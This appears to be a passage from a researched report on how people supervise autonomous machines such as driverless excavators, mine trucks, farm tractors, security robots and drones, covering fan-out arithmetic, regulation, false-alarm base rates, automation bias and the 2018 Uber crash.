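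Bedrock says its excavators can work beside other equipment without being surrounded by barriers. If a person or an unauthorised object comes too close, the machine stops until the area is clear. The company spent a year testing on active sites under human supervision before removing the operators.

The announcement describes the machines as "fully autonomous" and does not state where any remaining supervisors are or how many machines each one watches. *Una empresa está creando el Tesla de las excavadoras*, an article on the Spanish technology site Xataka, reports that nobody is at the controls but a human supervisor oversees the work and steps in when they think it necessary. People are therefore in the loop for the plan but on the loop, as supervisors, for the digging.

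NDTV Profit's *Two Years After It Started, Self-Driving Excavators Venture Bedrock Robotics* reports that Bedrock Robotics raised $600 million in October 2026 at a valuation of $4.1 billion. The funding is good evidence that investors expect contractors to buy the system, but it isn't evidence about safety.

Caterpillar, the American equipment maker, showed a wider range of machines at a trade show in January 2026. *Caterpillar Previews 5 Autonomous Equipment Lines at CES* (Waldschmidt, 2026) describes a company video in which an excavator, a wheel loader, a bulldozer, a compactor and a haul truck work with empty cabs. Caterpillar gave few technical details at the event. Its chief technology officer, Jaime Mineart, said the machines' data would support human oversight, "ensuring speed without sacrificing control".

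Caterpillar has a longer record at Luck Stone's Bull Run stone quarry in Virginia. A driverless fleet of 100-ton trucks started work there around late 2024 and, by the company's count, had hauled more than two million tons by January 2026. At 100 tons a load, that is over 20,000 trips. Mineart said operators and site managers had moved from driving to managing the fleet.

| Machine | In the cab | Human supervisor | Basis of the account |
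|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu's excavator at a waste plant | Nobody | Can take control in an emergency | The developers' own tests, in Zhao and colleagues |
| Bedrock's excavators on building sites | Nobody | Watches and can step in | Company announcement; Xataka for the supervisor |
| Gravis tablet system | Operator, when used as a digging guide | The operator, or a person directing the machine by tablet | Company claims in Power Progress |
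| Caterpillar's trucks at Bull Run | Nobody | Staff who manage the fleet | Company claims in Waldschmidt |

Almost all the performance figures come from companies that make the machines or have chosen to use them. Fast Company's *This drum roller doesn't need a driver* describes a typical case, in which a contractor in Austin, Texas, ran a driverless roller on an airport extension for 30 days. The contractor reports that daily downtime fell from six hours to under one, with no accidents. The drop in downtime is large enough to take seriously, even though the contractor has an interest in the result. The accident record is much less informative, because a roller with a human driver would also usually go a month without hurting anyone.

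### Why a mine needs less supervision than a building site

Driverless trucks were common in mining well before anyone took the operator out of an excavator on a building site. People in Perth, for example, supervise driverless trucks at Rio Tinto's iron ore mines in the far north-west of Australia, more than a thousand kilometres away. Builders took longer, Mineart said, because people considered their sites "too variable, too chaotic, too hard to map and predict".

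The main advantage of a mine over a building site is that the mining company controls who goes in. It can keep pedestrians off the haul roads, put a tracking device on every vehicle and train everyone who enters. The trucks drive the same few roads between the digging face and the crusher for months, so engineers can map the roads once and update the map as the pit grows. On a building site, electricians, delivery drivers and inspectors come and go, and the excavator changes the ground that everyone else walks on.

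A haul truck can also respond to emergencies better than an excavator can. If its sensors detect something in the road, it can brake and wait, which usually means only some lost production. An excavator can stop for a person it detects, but lidar and cameras cannot detect a gas pipe under half a metre of soil, so avoiding buried pipes depends mostly on whoever surveyed the site and drew the plan.

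Some of this contrast comes from differences in the jobs rather than the places. Driving a known road is easier than digging, and an excavator in a mine still has to deal with unstable ground. Zhao and colleagues, who also tested their machine at a mine, describe landfalls that had caused accidents there. But a mine's owner can simplify the machine's surroundings, which lets the machine work longer before it needs help.

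Bedrock's approach is harder because it relies on sensors instead of the fence and gate used at a mine. If this works as well as the company claims, building sites could need nearly as little supervision as mines. Confirming this will take a longer record than a few months on a handful of sites, preferably one that someone outside Bedrock has checked.

### How many machines one person can supervise

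The number of machines that one person can supervise at once is called the *fan-out*. It depends on *neglect time*, which is how long a machine works acceptably without attention from its supervisor, and *interaction time*, which is how long the supervisor needs to set it going again. The computer scientists Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich related them in a simple formula:

*fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1*

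Suppose each excavator works for nine minutes and then needs one minute of help from a supervisor. After helping the first machine, she can spend one minute on each of nine others before the first needs her again. She can therefore run ten machines, which is nine minutes of work divided by one minute of help, plus the first machine.

The engineer Mary Cummings, who studied how many drones one operator can control, added *waiting time* to the interaction time. A machine waits when its supervisor is busy with another one or hasn't noticed that it needs help. If each excavator waits half a minute before getting its minute of help, the formula becomes 9 ÷ 1.5 + 1, and the fan-out falls from ten to seven.

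Better machines raise the fan-out quickly. If the excavator can work for 99 minutes and still needs only one minute of help, one person can supervise 100 of them, or 67 with the half-minute wait. But the interaction time may rise too, because after an hour and a half away the supervisor may have to work out what the machine has dug, why it stopped and what has changed around it. If that takes five minutes, the fan-out drops from 100 to about 20, even though the machine is just as capable.

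The formula is best read as an upper limit because it assumes that calls for help arrive at even intervals, and in practice they can come together. If heavy rain stops ten excavators at once and each needs a minute of the supervisor's time, the last one waits nine minutes. The formula also allows no spare time, so a supervisor with ten machines is busy every minute of her shift.

Neglect time also depends on where the machine works. Baidu's excavator ran for 24 hours in an indoor waste plant. If ten minutes of attention had then been enough for another day, the formula would give a fan-out of 145. That test wouldn't justify putting one person in charge of 145 excavators on building sites, because the same machine might need help every few minutes beside a busy road.

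A more serious limitation for safety is that fan-out accounts only for the help machines need to keep working, and a machine about to break an unmapped pipe may appear to be working normally. A supervisor who divides her time equally among ten excavators watches each one for a tenth of the time, and with 100 machines, for a hundredth. She is still in the loop when a machine stops and waits for her instructions, but usually not when a machine has failed to detect a danger, even if she has a stop button for every machine and her attention never lapses.

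### What each further machine saves

Fan-out directly affects cost. Suppose a supervisor costs $60 an hour. This figure is only an illustration, and the percentages are the same for any wage.

| Machines per supervisor | Supervision cost per machine per hour | Saving from the previous step | Saving as a share of the original cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $60.00 | – | – |
| 10 | $6.00 | $54.00 | 90% |
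| 100 | $0.60 | $5.40 | 9% |
| No supervisor | $0.00 | $0.60 | 1% |

Going from one machine per person to ten cuts supervision wages by 90 per cent. Going from ten to 100 saves another 9 per cent of the original amount, and removing the supervisor altogether saves the last 1 per cent. Saving on wages therefore gives an owner a strong reason to have each person supervise many machines, but only a weak reason to remove the last supervisor.

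The last step, removing the supervisor, is also the hardest technically. To get from ten machines per person to 100, engineers must stretch the neglect time from nine minutes to 99. Running with no supervisor requires a machine that never needs help, or an owner willing to leave it idle when it does. Elliot Katz, whose company Phantom Auto sold software for operating forklifts remotely, said in Tech Brew's 2021 article *What we get wrong about machines taking our jobs, part 2* that a customer cannot use a forklift that gets stuck. The article predicts that the ratio of operators to machines will go from one-to-one to one-to-many, "But not 0-to-many." Katz had an obvious interest in that prediction, but the arithmetic supports it. Robotaxi companies also keep staff who help their cars remotely.

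At 60 cents an hour for each machine, a supervisor costs $1,200 per machine over a year of 2,000 working hours. The owner is better off keeping her if she prevents more than that in damage and lost work. One broken gas main could cost far more, although with 100 machines to look after, she may well miss the danger. Most of her value probably comes from getting stopped machines working again.

Supervision costs an owner idle machine time as well as wages, and the idle time can be a further reason to reduce supervision. The seven excavators that each wait half a minute for help are idle for half a minute in every ten and a half, or nearly 5 per cent of the time. If an hour of a machine's work is worth $200, the waiting costs about $9.50 an hour, while the machine's share of the supervisor's wage is about $8.60. The owner would then gain more from removing the delays than from removing the supervisor.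 Better software or more supervisors might remove the delays, but so would letting the machines carry on without asking. That last option saves very little in wages, but it moves the supervisor from in the loop to on the loop, or out of it.

### California's operator at the controls

The law, rather than the owner, can set how many machines each person supervises. When Tech Brew's article appeared, American drone companies needed one pilot for every drone in the air, because regulators mostly required pilots to keep their aircraft in sight. The former head of a drone company estimated that in 90 per cent of commercial flights the pilot did little more than load a flight plan and press a button.

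California has a similar rule for farms. Section 3441 of the state's workplace safety code, reproduced in the California Department of Industrial Relations' *Operation of Agricultural Equipment*, requires self-propelled farm equipment moving under its own power to "have an operator stationed at the vehicular controls". The operator may stand elsewhere on the vehicle if the necessary controls are within reach. Under a narrow exception, the operator of a machine that follows a furrow at no more than two miles per hour may walk alongside it, but must stay within ten feet of the controls and have a good view of the route and any workers nearby.

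The rule dates from the 1970s. According to the farm-policy outlet Agri-Pulse, it was meant to prevent rollovers and to stop drivers from jumping off moving machines, which had killed and injured field workers. It limits each person to one driverless tractor, however long the tractor can safely work alone.

Farm groups and manufacturers have been trying to change the California rule since 2019 (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). When the first petition was reviewed, Cal/OSHA, the state's workplace safety agency, found a "dearth of empirical study" on the safety of autonomous equipment, and the Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board, which writes the rules, rejected the petition. Monarch Tractor, which makes electric tractors that can run with or without a driver, filed a second petition in December 2021. The board rejected that one by four votes to three in June 2022, Precision Farming Dealer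 reported.

Monarch was already running a trial under a temporary exemption, and the board told its staff to follow the results. In November 2025 the company filed layoff notices for 97 workers. Michael Miiller of the California Association of Winegrape Growers told The Mendocino Voice that the effort had reached an impasse anyway, because labour unions wanted safety data from California farms and the law prevented anyone from collecting it.

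Miiller's complaint is reasonable but overstated. Companies can legally collect such data under an experimental exemption like Monarch's, and Agri-Pulse reports that a second company, Agtonomy, has applied for one. Driverless machines also work in other states, but accident records generally do not separate autonomous tractors from ordinary ones, so the state's advisory committee found almost no injury figures from anywhere. Rob Carrion, who represented a union of equipment operators on the committee, asked for records of accidents and near misses. That seems the right request, since near misses are much more common than injuries and would show problems sooner.

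The two sides are also considering different people's safety. Bryan Little of the California Farm Bureau argued in an earlier Agri-Pulse report that taking the operator off the tractor eliminates the hazard altogether. This is true for a driver who might die in a rollover. But the driver also helped protect people picking fruit in the next row, and an inattentive or badly designed replacement would be a new hazard to them.

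Cal/OSHA applies roughly the same limit as mining companies. Agri-Pulse reports that the agency said in a 2024 memo that farmers could use driverless tractors if no workers were in the danger zone, which in practice means empty fields. Six robots at a vineyard near Hopland work under similar conditions, treating mildew with ultraviolet light after dark while a person in the field controls them. The county's agricultural commissioner told The Mendocino Voice that a field without employees is outside Cal/OSHA's jurisdiction, though the agency had not confirmed her interpretation to the paper.

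In November 2024 the board ordered its staff to convene an advisory committee, which met three times. The staff then set out four options in 2025:

- Allow only light, slow, low-powered machines in fields where people are working.
- Require a safety driver or a nearby observer during testing.
- Make companies get approval for each type of machine before selling it, and report accidents and near misses.
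- Leave the rule alone for now.

Equipment makers disliked the first three, especially the testing rules, which borrowed from California's rules for self-driving cars. Their trade association, AEM, claimed in *California Advocacy* (2025) that approvals on that model could take close to a decade. AEM reports that on 20 November 2025 the board declined to vote on the committee's recommendation and asked for a faster solution. Agri-Pulse gives a more restrained account, in which the board's chair called the staff report purely informational and promised no early decision.

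The rule has not changed since. By the end of August 2026, the board had not formally proposed amending it and the state legislature had ended its session without resolving the matter, according to AG Information Network of the West's *Farm Bureau Weighs In as California Legislative Session Ends* (2026). The Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board's *Notice of Advisory Committee Meetings* lists a first stakeholder meeting on autonomous farm equipment for 1 December 2026. Until the board acts, California growers must still keep a person at the controls of each tractor whenever it moves among workers, even if one person could supervise ten of them.

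## Security robots: who decides when a machine confronts a person

A patrol robot drives much like a mine's haul truck. It follows familiar routes around a car park or campus and stops when something gets in its way. Its job gets harder when it meets someone who may have no right to be there. Security companies have mostly left people to decide whether to question that person, send a guard or call the police.

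### One alarm, step by step

Knightscope, a California company, rents out the K5, an unarmed robot that patrols outdoors at walking pace. It has ordinary and thermal cameras and a loudspeaker, and it reads number plates. Knightscope's *The Autonomous Security Force* sets out seven levels of response to an alarm, starting with the robot's sensors and ending with the police. The page is advertising, so it is more reliable on how the company divides up the decisions than on how well the system works.

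Suppose a K5 comes across a man beside a loading dock at two in the morning. Its thermal camera picks up a warm shape, which software classifies as a person in a place that should be empty. Other programs then either close the event as routine or pass it on. Meanwhile, still without a human operator involved, nearby cameras can turn towards the dock, the robot can move closer, and the system can play a recorded warning.

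If the software passes the event on, an analyst in a remote control room looks at the video and can talk to the man through the loudspeaker. If he says he is an electrician and holds up a badge, she can check his story with the client. If he ignores her, her supervisor assesses the risk and decides whether to send a guard. The guard deals with the man in person, and the company calls the police if the law seems to require it.

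| Step | Who or what decides | A possible mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Detect a shape | Sensors and software | Missing a man behind a lorry |
| Classify the event, then close it or pass it on | Software | Closing a real break-in as routine |
| Play a recorded warning | Software | Ordering the electrician to leave |
| Check the video and speak to the man | Analyst | Believing a false story |
| Send a guard | Analyst's supervisor | Sending nobody, or sending the guard too late |
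| Question or detain the man | Guard | Detaining someone innocent |
| Arrest him | Police | Arresting someone on poor evidence |

People are in the loop for every step that could lead to physical contact with the man, but the software can play the recorded warning before anyone has looked at the video. It can also close an event without human review. Knightscope claims that 90 per cent of alerts from older security systems are noise and that its software removes them. That would save a great deal of staff time, but analysts can't correct the software's mistakes about events they never see.

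Daxbot, an Oregon company, has run a simpler service. In early 2026 the city of Salem used three Daxbot robots for three months to deter trespassers in a downtown parking garage. According to 404 Media's *The Roboguard Revolution is Short-Circuiting*, the robots recorded number plates, photographed vehicles that broke the garage's rules and shared data with the police.

### How many robots, and how many people

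Reliable counts of patrol robots are scarce. Knightscope's *CEO Letter · Q1 2026* (2026) claims 434 clients and more than 10,000 "Machines & Agents in Network", but the company also sells emergency call towers and employs guards, so neither number shows how many robots are on patrol. Proof News, a non-profit outlet that worked with 404 Media, searched for deployments by any company since 2015 and found 21, of which at least 13 had ended. A search of contracts and news stories will miss private customers who never announced their robots, so 21 is probably too low.

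Knightscope's *Form 10-Q* (2026), a quarterly report to American financial regulators, records that the company bought Event Risk, a firm that supplies human guards, for about $18 million in February 2026. The guards brought in $2.4 million in less than five weeks, which was 40 per cent of Knightscope's revenue for the quarter. Revenue from robot subscriptions fell. The company lost $10.3 million over the quarter and warned of substantial doubt about whether it could stay in business.

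Knightscope spent over a decade selling robots as a replacement for some guard work, and the purchase has made it largely an employer of guards. Its chief executive, William Santana Li, told 404 Media that neither technology nor people can do everything, but the combination can be very powerful. He may be right, though he would have a reason to say so even if he were wrong. The purchase also lets Knightscope bid for contracts that require guards on site.

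The robots' documented failures are mostly mundane. One ran over a toddler's foot at a Silicon Valley shopping centre in 2016; the company said the robot had swerved and the child had run backwards into it. Another fell into a fountain in Washington in 2017. San Antonio's airport tried one for a month in 2024 and found that it struggled to scan badges, communicate and find its way around. It also didn't respond efficiently when a door alarm sounded. The airport turned down a one-year, $21,000 lease.

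Dublin, Ohio, ended its trial in May 2026 after less than ten months. WHIO's *Ohio city discontinues police robot program after failing to meet operational needs* reports that the city's contract for two robots cost just over $128,000, and that the city deployed only one. That robot identified no crimes and contributed to no arrests. This is limited evidence of failure, because a robot that deterred every crime would also lead to no arrests. To measure deterrence, the city would have needed to compare crime at similar places with and without a robot. The effect of Salem's robots is also unclear. Complaints about the city's garage have fallen sharply since the Daxbots left, but the police do not know whether to credit the robots or new traffic-calming devices.

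### Why the robot reports and does not act

The K5 has no arms, so it could detain a person only by blocking the way. Stronger hardware would not give it legal standing to arrest anybody. Private guards in the United States generally have little more power to arrest than any other citizen. In California, for example, a private person may arrest someone for an offence committed in their presence. They may also arrest someone for a felony they did not see, but only if the felony actually happened and they have reasonable cause to believe that this person did it. A robot can record an offence, but if it detained someone, its owner would have to defend the arrest as their own.

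The law on force also depends heavily on judgement at the scene. Since *Graham v. Connor* (1989), American courts have assessed police force by what a reasonable officer at the scene would have done, given the seriousness of the crime, the threat to others and whether the suspect was resisting or fleeing. State laws on self-defence and detention set the limits for guards. A man who reaches into his jacket may be getting out a badge or a knife. A guard can step back, ask him to stop and watch what he does. A machine that used force would need software that could make the same judgement, as well as evidence that would persuade a court.

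Companies also want a person to make the decision because somebody will have to answer for it. In *Human-in-the-Loop AI*, Connor Nash, a manager at the guard company Securitas, argues that a human check on critical actions preserves accountability and reduces liability. Securitas sells the services of people who make these checks, so the argument suits his employer, but it is still sensible. An analyst can explain why she sent a guard, and her employer can train her. The check won't necessarily protect the company, which can be liable for its staff's mistakes as well as its machines'. The check also helps little if she has ten seconds to look at a blurred picture. Knightscope describes its control-room supervisor as the named, accountable human in the loop, but naming supervisors doesn't give them the time or information to decide well.

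### A hundred false alarms for each intruder

Even a very accurate detector would produce mostly false alarms in a busy place. Suppose that it catches 99 per cent of intruders and wrongly flags only 1 per cent of innocent people. If 10,000 people walk past and one of them is an intruder, the expected numbers are:

- true alarms: 1 × 0.99 = 0.99
- false alarms: 9,999 × 0.01 = 99.99

The detector therefore raises about 100 false alarms for each true one, so any particular alarm has about a 1 per cent chance of being genuine. Someone who heard only that the detector was "99 per cent accurate" might expect about 99 per cent of its alarms to be genuine. But innocent people outnumber intruders so heavily that even the small share of them wrongly flagged far exceeds the number of intruders detected.

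The *base rate*, the proportion of passersby who are intruders, matters as much as the detector. The illustrative figures below are for the same detector in three places.

| Place | Intruders among 10,000 people | True alarms | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is genuine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Busy public square | 1 | about 1 | about 100 | 1% |
| Office car park at night | 100 | 99 | 99 | 50% |
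| Fenced and locked power station | 5,000 | 4,950 | 50 | 99% |

A fence keeps ordinary people out, so anyone a security robot meets inside it is much more likely to be a problem. An owner could reasonably let the same robot do more by itself inside a locked power station than in a public square.

In the public square, a robot that detained everyone it flagged would detain about 100 innocent people for each intruder it caught. An analyst who spent two minutes reviewing each alarm would need about three hours and twenty minutes to get through them. If a filter removed 90 per cent of the false alarms and kept the true one, she would need only 22 minutes. But the number of alarms removed is a poor guide to whether a filter works. Because 99 per cent of the alarms are false, a useless filter that closed all of them would be right 99 per cent of the time. A buyer should ask how many intruders the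 filter has missed, and measuring that requires tests with people playing intruders.

A confidence score can mislead staff in a similar way. Nash imagines a control room where a screen reports an intruder with 99.8 per cent confidence. The supposed intruder is a tired maintenance technician who has a badge but took a shortcut without swiping it. The score is trustworthy only if the developers calibrated it for a place where intruders are about as rare as they are at this site. Even a perfectly calibrated detector would have trouble with the technician. The software classified the event correctly, because he was in a restricted area and hadn't swiped in, but it had no information that he worked there. Nash expects a person to find that out before anyone locks the building or calls the police.

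Besides raising false alarms about innocent people, the robot films the 9,900 people it never flags and may store the number plates of those who drove, without any analyst deciding that it should. Critics of police robots often object more to this recording than to anything the machines might do physically, and human review of alarms does not address that objection. In 2021, New York's police returned a leased Boston Dynamics robot dog after a public outcry, in which the congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez called such machines "surveillance ground drones".

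### Armed robots with a person at the controls

In July 2016, Dallas police used a remote-controlled robot to kill a gunman who had shot dead five officers and was holding out in a college building. When negotiations failed, officers attached an explosive charge to a bomb-disposal robot, drove it close to him and set off the charge. They chose the target, the route and the moment, so this was teleoperation in the sense used for excavators, with people in the loop throughout.

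San Francisco's police sought permission for the same kind of last resort in 2022. On 29 November the Board of Supervisors, the city's elected council, approved an equipment policy that allowed it. The San Francisco Police Department's *San Francisco Police Issue Statement Regarding the Use of Remote-Controlled Robots* (2022) gives the vote as eight to three and quotes the police chief describing robots as a last resort in potentially deadly situations. After protests, the board reversed itself on 6 December.

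The Associated Press reported in *San Francisco supervisors bar police robots from using deadly force for now* (2022) that the San Francisco supervisors' second vote was unanimous, but Wynkoop reported in *Killer Police Robots Won't Be Coming to SF After All* that it was eight to three. Both report that the ban was provisional. The board sent the question back to a committee and could still allow deadly robots in limited cases.

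In San Francisco, all sides assumed that an officer would decide whether to kill with a robot, and they disputed whether distance would change that decision. ACLU of Northern California's *Lessons from San Francisco’s Killer Robot Debate* argues that robots let officers kill impersonally, which makes lethal force more likely. It is also reasonable to argue that robots make it less likely, because an officer who is not in danger has no need to shoot in self-defence and can wait. Dallas supports neither side very well, since the robot was used after a long standoff but also made the killing possible without risk to an officer. Keeping a person in the loop does not determine how readily that person will choose to kill.

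South Korea's SGR-A1 is harder to classify. Samsung Techwin developed this sentry gun in the 2000s for use along the border with North Korea. It can detect and track people with its cameras and challenge them for a password. Press accounts from 2007 described an automatic mode in which the gun could fire without a person's approval, although a Samsung engineer said at the time that a person ought to make the decision to fire. In 2010 a company spokesman denied that the gun could fire automatically at a person it had detected.

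Both accounts could be true if the army used a version without the automatic mode, or had the mode switched off. A promise of human control is hard for an outsider to verify by inspecting the weapon, because the same gun might need a soldier's approval under one software setting and not under another.

The border strip also shows the limits of relying on a high base rate. Hardly anyone is allowed there, so an alarm is much more likely to mean an armed intruder than it would be in a city. But some people who cross from the North are defectors, and a gun that treated everyone without the password as an enemy would kill people South Korea wants to let in. Battlefield weapons raise further problems because an enemy may leave a person much less time to decide.

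### Drones and the rule of one pilot each

A drone can reach a broken fence or an emergency call sooner than a guard or a K5. Police in Chula Vista, California, began sending drones to emergency calls in 2018. A trained operator watches the video and tells officers what to expect before they arrive. Like the patrol robot, the drone is used for reporting, and the officers on the ground still decide what to do about the people they meet.

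American aviation law has limited how many drones each operator can handle. Since 2016, the ordinary rules for small commercial drones, called Part 107, have required pilots to keep their aircraft in sight and fly only one at a time. Flying out of sight or flying several drones at once has required special permission from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Without it, a security company with drones at 20 warehouses would need a pilot at each one.

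On 7 August 2025, the FAA proposed replacement rules for longer flights, called Part 108. *FAA Invites Fresh Input On Expansive Drone Rule* (Ray, 2026) describes the proposal as a move from case-by-case exemptions to general standards, including ones for detecting and avoiding other aircraft. The company would be responsible for the flights instead of an individual pilot. An operations supervisor would oversee its whole programme, and flight coordinators would monitor largely automated flights and step in when necessary. One coordinator could watch several drones, so the pilot's role would shift from flying a single aircraft to being on the loop for many.

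An executive order had called for a final rule on drone flights beyond the pilot's sight by 1 February 2026, but a government shutdown and a reopened consultation delayed it, according to FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules*. In July a senior transport official said that the final rule would closely follow what the public had already seen. AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* reports that the White House's regulatory reviewers had held the rule since 10 July and that the FAA was legally required to issue it by 7 December 2026. Until a final rule takes effect, routine flights beyond the pilot's sight still need individual permission.

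The proposed rule is mainly about collisions. In many places, for example, it would require crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position to give way to drones, and pilots have objected to that. It does much less to settle how a security company should treat the people its drones find. Flying to a warehouse is easy to automate, so one coordinator could supervise 20 drones on patrol. But if two drones each find someone climbing a fence at the same moment, she can talk to only one of those people. Her company might therefore need more staff for confrontations than for flying, however many drones the aviation rules let one person supervise.

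### People who resist or deceive

People can learn how a security robot works, unlike the soil an excavator digs, which may be unexpected but does not adapt to the machine. A burglar can watch a robot's route for a week and arrive when it is on the far side of the building, or wear a reflective jacket to look like the maintenance technician. He can also set off false alarms every night until the control room stops taking them seriously.

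This makes a security robot's record harder to interpret. If an excavator misjudges one scoop in a thousand, its mistakes are probably spread across ordinary days. A robot that misses one intruder in a hundred may be missing everyone who crawls behind the parked lorries. Once other burglars learn this, they can do the same, and the 99 per cent detection rate will apply only to those who don't know the trick. Months of quiet nights are therefore weak evidence that the owner could safely do without the analyst. The engineer Mary Cummings told 404 Media that AI systems can perform "miserably" as soon as they leave the conditions of their training data, and intruders have every reason to create unfamiliar conditions.

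People are easy to fool too, and many guards will let in a confident man with a clipboard. But an analyst who doubts a man who says he is an electrician can ask which circuit he is repairing and call whoever hired him. She can also ask something different the next night, whereas a regular visitor faces the same test from a fixed recording each time.

Adam Pioth filmed a Daxbot at a business campus in Tempe, Arizona, as it ordered an onlooker to leave and the onlooker outwitted it. The video appeared on *America's Funniest Home Videos*. Pioth kept going back. He said that after a while the robots no longer shouted that he was trespassing, but would stop, look at him and carry on very slowly, and that some time later they were gone.

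## What a supervising person can and cannot catch

An analyst in a security control room and a supervisor of ten excavators both watch machines that nearly always work, and have to notice when one doesn't. Psychologists and engineers have studied this kind of monitoring for decades, mostly in industrial plants, aircraft and cars. Their results suggest that people do it rather badly, and that a more reliable machine can make them worse at it.

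### Why a reliable machine is hard to watch

Bainbridge (1983), in the classic account of the problem, *Ironies of Automation*, observed that designers automate whatever they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, whom they may regard as the unreliable part of the system. The operator must then check that the machine is working and take over when it isn't, and automation makes both jobs harder.

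Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep watching for a rare event longer than about half an hour. Designers can add an alarm, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working. They can also make the operator write down readings at intervals, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

The operator also loses track of what the machine is doing. People who ran a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has only monitored the process lacks that feel and has no time to develop it in an emergency.

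Manual skill fades gradually without practice. An experienced operator changes a plant's output in a few smooth steps, while a beginner overshoots, corrects and overshoots again. After years of only monitoring, an expert who takes over may control the plant like a beginner, and then struggle to tell whether an odd reading comes from the fault or from her own clumsy corrections. Bainbridge worried most about later generations of operators, who would never have run the plant by hand.

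These losses matter when the operator has to take over. She usually does so because something unusual has gone wrong, so she needs more skill than normal even though she has lost some of it. The machine may also have masked the problem. If an excavator's software compensates for a slow hydraulic leak, the bucket will move normally until the leak is too large to compensate for. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to fail obviously.

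Even an operator who never got tired or out of practice would miss some errors. Owners often install a computer because it decides faster or better than a person, and then ask a person to check its decisions. She can't repeat the calculation in time, so she can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. She may notice that a trench is heading towards a house, but she won't notice that it is ten centimetres too shallow.

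This account can be taken too far. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), an essay on the website of the safety researcher Sidney Dekker, argues that engineers tend to treat human variability as a liability, although few of their own solutions would work without it. Bainbridge partly shared this view. She pointed out that written procedures cannot cover every event, so employers train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to fill the gaps. People are good at supplying facts that the machine lacks, such as that the "intruder" in a restricted corridor is a technician with a badge, but they can do this only if they are looking and doubt the machine.

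### Following a wrong instruction

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence shows it is wrong. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people doing a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. Skitka's final report to NASA gives detailed figures for what appears to be the same experiment.

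Eighty students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target. They also watched four gauges and a map, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marker. There were 100 of these events. Half the students had a computer that announced events and told them how to respond. The researchers warned these students that the computer could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always accurate. The computer failed to announce six events and gave wrong instructions for another six.

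| Average result | With the computer | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed, of the six it failed to announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, out of six | 3.92 | – |
| Correct responses, out of 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Students without the computer hardly ever missed the six unannounced events, while students with it missed two in five. The students with the computer also followed about two-thirds of the wrong instructions, although the correct information was on the same screen. Only one student followed none of them.

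The students underestimated the computer, thinking on average that it announced about 81 per cent of events when it announced 94 per cent. Convincing people that a machine makes mistakes is therefore not enough to make them check it. Someone can follow a wrong instruction because she never looks at the gauge, because she looks but trusts the computer more, or because she looks without taking in what the gauge shows.

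The students with the computer still had the higher total score, because its help on the other 88 events outweighed the harm it did on these 12. That would justify installing it if only the average mattered, but a supervisor is there to catch events like these 12, and the computer made people much worse at them.

Mosier, Skitka and Heers ran a similar test with professional pilots instead of students working for course credit. The pilots were also liable to "remember" seeing expected readings that had never appeared. This is a problem for accident investigators as well as for pilots, since a supervisor may sincerely report checking something she did not check.

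Medicine shows a similar mixture of benefit and harm. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes a 2023 study in which 40 clinicians looked for torn ligaments in knee scans. With AI, their accuracy rose from 87.2 to 96.4 per cent, which cut their mistakes by over 70 per cent. The researchers attributed almost half of the remaining mistakes to automation bias. The system still seems worth using, but the clinicians could not be relied on to catch its errors.

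### Taking over in a moving car

Researchers have measured takeover times most thoroughly in cars. Typically, a volunteer sits in a simulator while the car drives itself, until an alarm signals her to take the wheel. In 2019, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues pooled 129 such studies and found a mean takeover time of about 2.7 seconds. The averages in individual experiments ranged from under a second to nearly 20 seconds. Drivers took longer if they were holding a phone or looking away from the road, and less time if they had already practised a takeover.

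Drivers also need time to regain full control after they take the wheel. In a 2014 simulator study by Natasha Merat and colleagues, they took about 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again, much like Bainbridge's rusty plant operator, who overshoots and corrects. Drivers on a dull commute may well do worse, because people in a simulator know that something is likely to happen.

The Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 had a human operator in the driver's seat. Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across the road at night, away from any crossing. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes when it approached her at 45 miles per hour.

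| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The car's sensors detect Herzberg |
| 1.2 | The software recognises an emergency |
| About 1 | The operator looks back at the road |
| 0.02 | The operator begins to steer |

The software tracked Herzberg throughout but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian. Smart Cities Dive reports that it switched between labels such as "vehicle" and "other", so it could not predict her path. By the time it detected the emergency, 1.2 seconds remained, less than half the average takeover time in the simulator studies. The operator had to see Herzberg herself, because waiting for the machine to signal a problem would probably have left her too little time to react, however good her reflexes.

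The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. Uber's operator was looking down towards her phone, and the investigators named her distraction as the probable cause. They also called prolonged distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency" and criticised Uber for doing too little to prevent it.

The operator's attention was unusually important because Uber had switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking while its system was driving. Uber had also designed that system not to brake hard when a crash was unavoidable, and relied on the operator to step in. The designers left a person with the part of the job that their machine could not do, which is close to what Bainbridge had warned about 35 years earlier. After the crash, Uber made the Volvo's safety systems available again during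 automated driving.

### Losing a skill

A 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* gives some of the first clinical evidence that AI assistance can erode a skill. Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors who performed colonoscopies, camera examinations of the bowel, at four Polish centres that had introduced software to mark possible growths on the screen. They compared examinations done without the software in the three months before and the three months after its introduction.

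Before the doctors began using the software, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients. Afterwards, when they worked without it again, they found one in 22.4 per cent of 648 patients. The drop was six percentage points, with a plausible range of about 1.6 to 10.5.

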